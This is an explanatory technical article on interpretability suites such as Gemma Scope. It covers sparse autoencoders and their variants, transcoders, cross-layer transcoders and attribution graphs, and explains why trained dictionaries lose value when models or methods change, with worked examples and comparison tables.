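# How trained interpretability suites lose value when the decomposition method changes

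## What a trained interpretability suite is and how it loses value

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Since 2023 much of this work has relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the internal state of one language model to split that state into parts a person can name. Training SAEs well is expensive, so a few groups have trained large collections and released them for free. A suite is such a collection together with the labels, web pages and code that make it usable. Google DeepMind published one of the largest, Gemma Scope, in July 2024 for its Gemma 2 models.

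A suite can become less useful even though its files stay the same, because researchers move on to a newer model, a better way of decomposing models appears, or tests show that the tools do less than people had hoped.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer of the model changes. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer, the standard design for language models, in terms that later interpretability work adopted. In these terms, the running vector for a token is the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP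 (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

The hidden units of an MLP layer are its neurons, and one layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many neurons below as the stream has dimensions, and just as many above. All of these neurons communicate through the stream.

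Some neurons stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped all would, but many respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that became active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a list of what one responds to explains very little.

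### The superposition hypothesis

One proposed explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. If each feature is rarely active, few are active at the same time, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out most of the interference.

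"Toy Models of Superposition" showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

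This is good evidence that superposition can happen, but much weaker evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron even without superposition. A good deal of theory still builds on the superposition hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on how wide a layer must be before its features can be read back. However, some researchers studying raw neurons have recently disputed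 how much real models depend on superposition.

If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to find a list of directions instead of inspecting neurons one at a time. The list should have more directions than there are dimensions, with any given activation using only a few of them. Mathematicians call the search for such a list dictionary learning, and several established algorithms for it already existed. Bricken and colleagues tried some of these but chose a cruder method, the sparse autoencoder, because it could train on billions of examples and was about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use. In the run they studied most closely, they split 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

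### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the baseline version. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$,

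$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following loss small over billions of activations:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

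The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The other term, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most strengths to zero. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should learn.

An example with two dimensions and three features can be worked by hand. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and researchers have labeled them "cats", "baseball" and "French". The encoder uses the same three directions, with an offset of −0.2 for each feature. There is no decoder offset, and $\lambda$ = 0.4. The input activation is (2, 0.5).

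- The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, which gives 2.0, −0.8 and −1.6.
- With the offset these become 1.8, −1.0 and −1.8, and ReLU leaves 1.8, 0 and 0. Only "cats" is active.
- The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0).
- The reconstruction misses by (0.2, 0.5), a squared error of 0.29. The penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 1.01.

A strength of 2.0 would have rebuilt the activation better, with an error of 0.25, but the penalty would have risen to 0.80 and the loss to 1.05. Training therefore favors the understated value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this bias shrinkage, and their redesign was meant to remove it. Gemma Scope uses a later remedy, the JumpReLU, which leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Gemma Scope's penalty counts the active features, regardless of their strength.

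Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers: the average count of active features per token (L0), and how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its real activations. Both are easy to compute, but neither measures whether the features help explain the model.

### What Gemma Scope contains and what it cost

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in the technical report, *Gemma Scope*, that they built the suite because earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, often in proprietary models that outsiders could not study. Tracing a computation through a model takes dictionaries at every step, so they trained dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The sizes below are features per dictionary.

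| Gemma 2 model | Every layer, all three sites | Selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16K and 66K | 33K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16K and 131K | 33K, 66K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

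The suite is large mainly because it covers every layer and site. Twenty-six layers, three sites and two sizes make 156 SAEs for the 2B model, and the same calculation gives 252 for the 9B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The team also varied the sparsity at each site, which brings the number of released SAEs above 2,000. The smallest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-feature ones on 16 billion, and the others on 8 billion. The release also included one set of transcoders, a related tool that imitates what an MLP layer does.

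The whole effort used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B. An SAE trains on activations, so the team first ran the language models over the text and saved the activations, about 20 pebibytes in all. Eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Few university groups could repeat any of this, which is the main argument for publishing a suite.

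### The parts of a suite

The weights are the encoder and decoder matrices with their offsets and thresholds. A 16K dictionary for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers each, has about 75 million weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, links to nine repositories of these weights.

On its own, a feature is a direction and an index number. Its label usually comes from another language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE, recorded where each feature was active, and showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages per feature with the active tokens marked. Llama then proposed a description. To score it, they gave the description to a language model and asked which of several new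 passages would activate the feature. Labeling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars, so labeling all of Gemma Scope would cost perhaps 6,000, far less than training. In the 131K dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer could not be labeled because they were never active in the sample.

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts data from many suites, gives each feature a page with its label, passages that activate it, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. For example, it labels one feature of Llama Scope, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". The passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, so visitors can also test the feature on their own text, a check that *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* treats as crucial.

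Loading code connects the weights to a running model. With SAELens, a widely used Python library, a researcher specifies a release and a dictionary and gets back a working SAE and a record of the model and the point inside it where the SAE belongs. The release labels the SAEs with an average L0 closest to 100 as "canonical" for users who do not want to choose among sparsity levels.

Findings that people build on a suite are tied to specific dictionaries. For example, Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. It is feature 157 in the layer 32 dictionary with 131K features and an average of 51 active. Feature 157 in a dictionary trained on the same layer at a different sparsity is very likely about something else, because training starts from random weights and nothing fixes the order of the features.

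### Why the weights fit one model

A dictionary for vectors of 2,304 numbers cannot accept a vector of any other length. But equal length is not enough, because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

In the small example, rotating the stream by a quarter turn changes the activation from (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2). The rotated model is in the same state and will give the same output. But the old dictionary's encoder now computes −0.5, 1.9 and −1.3, subtracts 0.2 from each, and ends with "baseball" active at 1.7 and "cats" at zero. The squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.68, but the more serious problem is that the label is wrong and no error message appears.

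*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. But the coordinates of two separately trained models still do not line up, because each model starts from its own random numbers. There is therefore no reason to expect a dictionary for one to fit the other.

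A suite can still work after its model is fine-tuned. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version, the one adapted for chat. These SAEs harmed the model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version did. Their reconstruction error was somewhat higher, perhaps because chat training adds a few features that matter little for predicting the next token. However, a suite cannot be carried over to a new model trained from scratch. Even on the right model, it depends on unaltered activations, and SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that a common preprocessing step "may break your SAE".

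### Three ways to lose value

A suite can lose its users even if it still works perfectly. In 2026, Neuronpedia still hosts the SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with 24,576 features for the first layer and instructions for loading them. The SAEs give the same output for the same input as when they were released, but the number of people with questions that these features would help answer can fall.

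A suite can lose value through model turnover, because its users may want to study a newer model and its weights don't transfer. Google's *Gemma Scope* page for developers now opens with Gemma Scope 2, a successor for the Gemma 3 models. Lower down, Google writes that the original "remains available" for people who work with Gemma 2. According to the SAELens guide, Gemma 2 has the more mature tools and Gemma 3 needs a component still in beta, so better technical support does not explain the newer suite's prominence.

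Dictionaries can lose their appeal even to researchers who still study the same model, because a new decomposition method may come to be preferred for the same task. This has already happened in a mild form with Gemma 2. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* offers dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B that use a newer training scheme at the same residual-stream sites as the older ones. A user who switches keeps the model and the loading library but gets a new list of features, and has to label them and recheck old findings against them.

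A suite can lose value through reappraisal, even without a new model or method. Researchers compare it with a simple baseline, such as a linear probe (a classifier trained directly on the activations with labeled examples), and conclude that it is less useful than they had believed. Gemma Scope's technical report left room for such a reappraisal. It says that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and its list of open problems includes using SAEs on real tasks "compared to fair baselines". Less than a year later, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning stated in its title that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites that paper.

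These causes are hard to separate in practice. A poor result against a baseline gives researchers a reason to look for a new method, and a new model is a natural time to adopt one. Gemma Scope 2 changed both the model and the method. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* overview, it covers Gemma 3 and adds Matryoshka training and new kinds of transcoder. Someone who left the 2024 suite for its successor might have wanted the newer model, the newer tools or both, and a fall in downloads would not show which.

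## From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

Gemma Scope 2 adopted both Matryoshka training and new kinds of transcoder, and the two affect older suites differently. Matryoshka training still produces an SAE, which decomposes and reconstructs an activation, so the result can replace any older SAE at the same place in the model. A transcoder has nearly the same architecture but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can replace only the SAEs trained on MLP layers, but it also shows which inputs made a feature active, which an SAE alone cannot do.

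### New versions of the sparse autoencoder

Between April and July 2024, researchers published three successors to the ReLU SAE. All of them addressed shrinkage, the bias that gave "cats" a strength of 1.8 instead of 2 in the earlier example. For a single feature whose true strength is $a$, the original loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce the bias but leave more features active.

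The gated SAE came first. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) split the encoder into a gate, which decides whether a feature is active, and a separate estimate of the feature's strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs to reconstruct activations comparably well.

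In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. They also reduced the number of dead features, which never activate. Up to 90% of the features in their tests died without countermeasures. With a better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term, only 7% did, even in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

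A TopK SAE keeps the same number of features active on every token, however simple or complicated the text. A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each feature, so the number can vary. The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on any single activation, which leaves no gradient to train on. The average loss over many activations does change, because some of them fall close to the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimated the gradient of this average from the activations in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave better reconstructions than gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. They also took less computation to train than either. Raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable.

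Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Training can then leave the general feature off whenever "lion" appears, because the specific one already does the work. Anyone who relies on the general feature's label will be wrong about those cases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained several nested dictionaries inside one SAE. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes it, the first $m_i$ features must rebuild the activation without help from the rest:

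$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = D_{0:m_i}\, z_{0:m_i} + b$$

Here $D$ holds the feature directions and $z$ their strengths. Training applies this requirement at several sizes, from a small first group of features up to the whole dictionary. The early features have to cover general concepts because the smaller groups don't include the more specific features that come later. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these SAEs tend to do best or nearly best on sparse probing, a test of how well a few features can sort texts by properties such as sentiment. But the method does not ensure that two training runs will find the same features.

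Users of a suite can adopt any of these variants without changing their questions, though they have to label the features and recheck old findings, as with any new dictionary. The benefit to them is harder to judge because most of these comparisons measure reconstruction at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could score perfectly on that measure and reveal nothing about the model.

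### The same architecture with a different target

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, June 2024) introduced transcoders as a working method. Two other groups had suggested the idea earlier but not explored it. The skip transcoder followed in January 2025. In the formulas below, $x$ is the input of an MLP layer, $y$ is its output, and $\sigma$ is a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK.

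| Tool | Formula | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP output | $\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,y + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$ | $y$ |
| Transcoder | $\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$ | $y$ |
| Skip transcoder | $\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$ | $y$ |

Training minimizes the squared distance between $y$ and $\hat{y}$ in all three, with an added sparsity penalty if $\sigma$ is ReLU. The SAE and the transcoder differ only in the vector that the encoder receives, which determines what the weights have to learn.

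Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, which stand for "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". The MLP has one unit, which takes the first two numbers, $t$ and $c$, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t + c - 1)$, and writes the result to the third. On a prompt about the capital of Texas, the MLP's input is (1, 1, 0) and its output is (0, 0, 1). An SAE on the output has an "Austin" feature that detects the direction (0, 0, 1) and writes the same direction back. On this prompt, the feature activates at strength 1.

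Now take a text that mentions Texas often but has nothing to do with capitals, with the input (2, 0, 0). The output is again (0, 0, 1), so the SAE gives the same reading as before. A transcoder feature for this unit has the encoder direction (1, 1, 0), an offset of −1 and the decoder direction (0, 0, 1). Its strength is 1 on both prompts, but the transcoder also shows how much each input contributes. On the first prompt, "Texas" and "capital" each contribute 1. On the second, "Texas" contributes 2 and "capital" contributes nothing, so a researcher can see that the model arrived at Austin for a poor reason.

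The example also shows why feeding a published SAE different vectors does not turn it into a transcoder. If the SAE receives the MLP's input (1, 1, 0), its encoder reads the value for "Austin", which is zero, so the SAE predicts that the layer will output nothing. If the transcoder receives the MLP's output (0, 0, 1), it computes 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero.

According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), researchers usually start an SAE with an encoder and decoder that mirror each other, so that each feature writes the direction it detects. A transcoder has no identity function to approximate, and its decoder starts at zero. A group that wants transcoders for a model it has already covered with SAEs must therefore train them from scratch. The activations saved for MLP-output SAEs would not be enough, because a transcoder also needs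 the matching MLP inputs.

### Tracing features through an MLP layer

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to use transcoders to find circuits, the small parts of a model's computation that produce a particular behavior. With SAEs before and after an MLP layer, a researcher has to trace one feature's influence on another through thousands of neurons. The usual shortcut is to calculate how much the later feature changes when the earlier one changes slightly. In the Austin example, that rate is 1 for "Texas" when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so "Texas" can appear to matter on one prompt and not on another, even though the layer is the same.

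Transcoders separate what depends on the prompt from what does not. If feature $i$ in one layer affects feature $j$ in a later layer directly, through the residual stream, its contribution is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the later one. Imagine a "Dallas" feature in an earlier layer, with the decoder direction (0.8, 0, 0). Its product with the Austin feature's encoder is 0.8 on every prompt. If "Dallas" is active at 1.25, it contributes 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The 0.8 says something about the model in general, and the 1.25 about this text.

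Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well they could use such weights to interpret features without reading any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced the strongest connections back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature activated on semicolons in academic citations, then checked the texts and found that it did.

They also compared the dictionaries themselves. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia 410M, an open model, and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, too small a difference to mean much. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders harmed the model's predictions no more than SAEs of equal sparsity did. However, the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders,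 which could have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

Their most detailed case was the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. In the eleventh of the model's 12 MLP layers, transcoder features reproduced this behavior better than the same number of neurons when fewer than 24 were used. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because it raised the score of every year equally. A short list of readable features can therefore still include one that makes the explanation worse. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved between two tokens but not why.

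### Do transcoders have better features?

In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), at the nonprofit research organization EleutherAI, made a stronger case for transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained both tools on the MLP layers of four models, using TopK and 8 billion tokens of text for each dictionary. They compared the features using the automatic labeling method from 2024, with Llama 3.1 70B writing and testing the descriptions. "Detection" is the earlier test on whole passages, and in "fuzzing" the model judges whether a highlighted token activated the feature. Guessing would score 50% on both.

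The group also replaced the model's MLP output with each dictionary's output and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The table compares SAEs with skip transcoders.

| Model and active features | Fuzzing, SAE / skip (%) | Detection, SAE / skip (%) | Increase in loss, SAE / skip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | 71.8 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
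| Pythia 410M, 32 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders performed better in every comparison. On Gemma 2 2B, their lead in interpretability was smallest, at about four points, and their advantage in loss was largest.

Imitating the layer seems to have made the features easier to describe, while the skip connection seems to have made the replacement accurate. On Pythia 160M, Paulo and colleagues also tested plain transcoders, whose fuzzing scores of 85.4% and 83.7% were close to those of the skip version. But plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23% and 1.46%, more than the SAEs did. The skip connection is a full matrix, with about 5.3 million numbers for Gemma 2 2B, and the feature labels don't cover it. They left its interpretation for later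 work, so part of the improved accuracy comes from an unexplained component.

They also reported tests in which transcoders had no clear advantage. Sparse probing gave similar results for both tools, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Even this surprised the group, because a transcoder only has to keep the information the MLP layer uses. Feature absorption was about as common as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. Changing the training target does not fix problems in how dictionaries learn, and the group suggested that Matryoshka training might help both tools. This is a reason to treat new SAE variants and transcoders as separate developments that a suite can combine.

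### A language model with known features

Nobody knows which units a language model actually uses, so neither interpretability scores nor loss can show whether a dictionary has found them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which these units are known. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token contribute to the output, which pushed the neurons to specialize. In a test where guessing scores 0.5, descriptions of these neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

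The group then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would reach about 0.24, so the SAE had recovered rather little. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower.

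This is surprising because the SAE seemed to have the easier task. It receives the vector it must rebuild, and in this model that vector is always a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, as SAEs assume, so a perfect SAE solution existed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can find other lists of directions that rebuild the outputs nearly as well. A transcoder has fewer ways to go wrong because its features must also become active for the right inputs.

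The model's MLP layers were built like a TopK transcoder, which could have favored the transcoder. To partly address this, the group repeated the comparison in four other settings: 4 active features, 16 active features, Matryoshka training, and BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. The transcoder outperformed the SAE on every measure in every setting, and its similarity to the real output directions was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's. Matryoshka training lowered the similarity to 0.559 for the transcoder and 0.365 for the SAE, perhaps because the neurons in this model have no hierarchy for it to find. If so, the result is weak evidence about the value of Matryoshka training elsewhere.

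It is unclear whether the result holds in models whose neurons were never forced to specialize. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the sparse one, and found that each mixed about 150 of the original neurons. That compressed layer resembles a real language model more closely, but the comparison between SAEs and transcoders used the sparse one. The concepts involved, such as loud noises or a lesson learned at the end of a story, are also far simpler than those a large model must represent.

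The difference in reconstruction, at least, does not seem to carry over to a large model. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two tools on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, at three depths and in both its image and text streams. In all six cases transcoders matched SAEs or did modestly better, far short of a factor of 3.8. We don't know whether they also recover more of the real features, because FLUX has no list of real features to check against. The testbed is good evidence that SAEs can miss features even under ideal conditions, but it can't tell us how many they miss in Gemma.

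### Why transcoders do not replace the whole suite

A transcoder describes what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not what the stream already contained or what attention moved between tokens. Of the 156 standard SAEs in Gemma Scope for the 2B model, only the 52 trained on MLP outputs have transcoders as a direct alternative. The other 104 cover attention outputs and the residual stream. They are still useful for finding which concepts are present halfway through the model, or for changing the model's behavior by adding a feature to the stream. Paulo and colleagues could not run the standard tests for removing knowledge or concepts, because these tests require features that represent everything in the stream at a given point.

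They proposed getting around this by adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's skip connection, so that it predicts the whole stream after the MLP layer. But the identity matrix only copies the incoming stream, without dividing it into features. Their more persuasive argument is that SAEs on neighboring layers of the stream learn very similar features, so a suite that covers every layer uses much of its training compute on near-duplicates. Dictionaries on neighboring MLP layers overlap much less.

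Transcoders also carry a risk that SAEs largely avoid, which is that they can reproduce a layer's output by a different route from the one the layer takes. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and the description is usable if its features are understandable and rebuild the activation. A transcoder is also supposed to show how the layer arrived at its output. Chris Olah of Anthropic admitted that he underappreciated how big a change this was when transcoders appeared. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of how it can go wrong.

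The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each number it receives, using two neurons per number: $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in one experiment 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this whole input and produces the whole answer, although the layer itself processes this input like any other. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

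Suppose the extra feature has strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that value to the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.5, the real layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), while this feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A researcher who relied on the feature would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs, although in the real layer each depends on only one.

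The error shows up in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. This removed the false feature, though some others remained slightly distorted. Olah asked readers to treat the result as preliminary, and noted that a transcoder can stray only so far when it replaces a single layer and has to match that layer's real output.

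Real transcoders do stray from the computation of the MLP layers they imitate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested 13 published transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely copied single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Olah had warned that even a good transcoder should not match perfectly, because features spread over many neurons blur the layer's Jacobian. That could explain a score below 1, but 0.05 is hard to explain this way, especially since most of the remaining features did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

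The problem may be worse for cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in another toy model, that these transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps with the same result.

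## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all of a model's MLP layers at once. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method that uses a CLT to explain single outputs. A researcher picks a prompt and draws a graph of the features that led to the model's next token. The CLT takes a lot of compute to train and fits only one model. Most of the other steps work with any dictionary that predicts MLP outputs from MLP inputs, so they can still be used if the CLT is replaced.

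### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Each CLT feature belongs to one layer, where its encoder reads the residual stream. It has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ the MLP output there and $a^\ell$ the feature strengths, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big)$$

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

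The prediction for layer 3 is therefore a sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. All layers train together, to minimize

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert$ is the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking activation strengths and lengthening decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty is only slightly larger for a very strong feature than for a fairly strong one.

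The extra decoders help because models often repeat and strengthen the same information over many layers. Suppose the first MLP layer writes "Copenhagen" into the residual stream at strength 1. The second reads this and adds another 1, and the third reads the total of 2 and adds 2. Ordinary per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one for each MLP layer, need three features for this, while a CLT needs one, in layer 1, with decoders that write 1, 1 and 2 at the three layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Their PLTs gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

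The shorter description can be wrong about causes. If someone deleted the second layer's output in the example, the real third layer would read 1 and add only 1, but the CLT would still predict 2. In the real case, the PLT graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other, which the CLT graph did not show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week study, found that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage such rewriting. It also gives preliminary evidence that PLTs and CLTs sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behavior in real language models.

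Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes for two of its own models.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Total features, smallest to largest CLT | 300K to 10M | 300K to 30M |
| Training tokens, largest CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token, largest CLT | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, largest CLT | 11.5% | 21.7% |

### The replacement model

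Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the figure. PLTs did worse, as did the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

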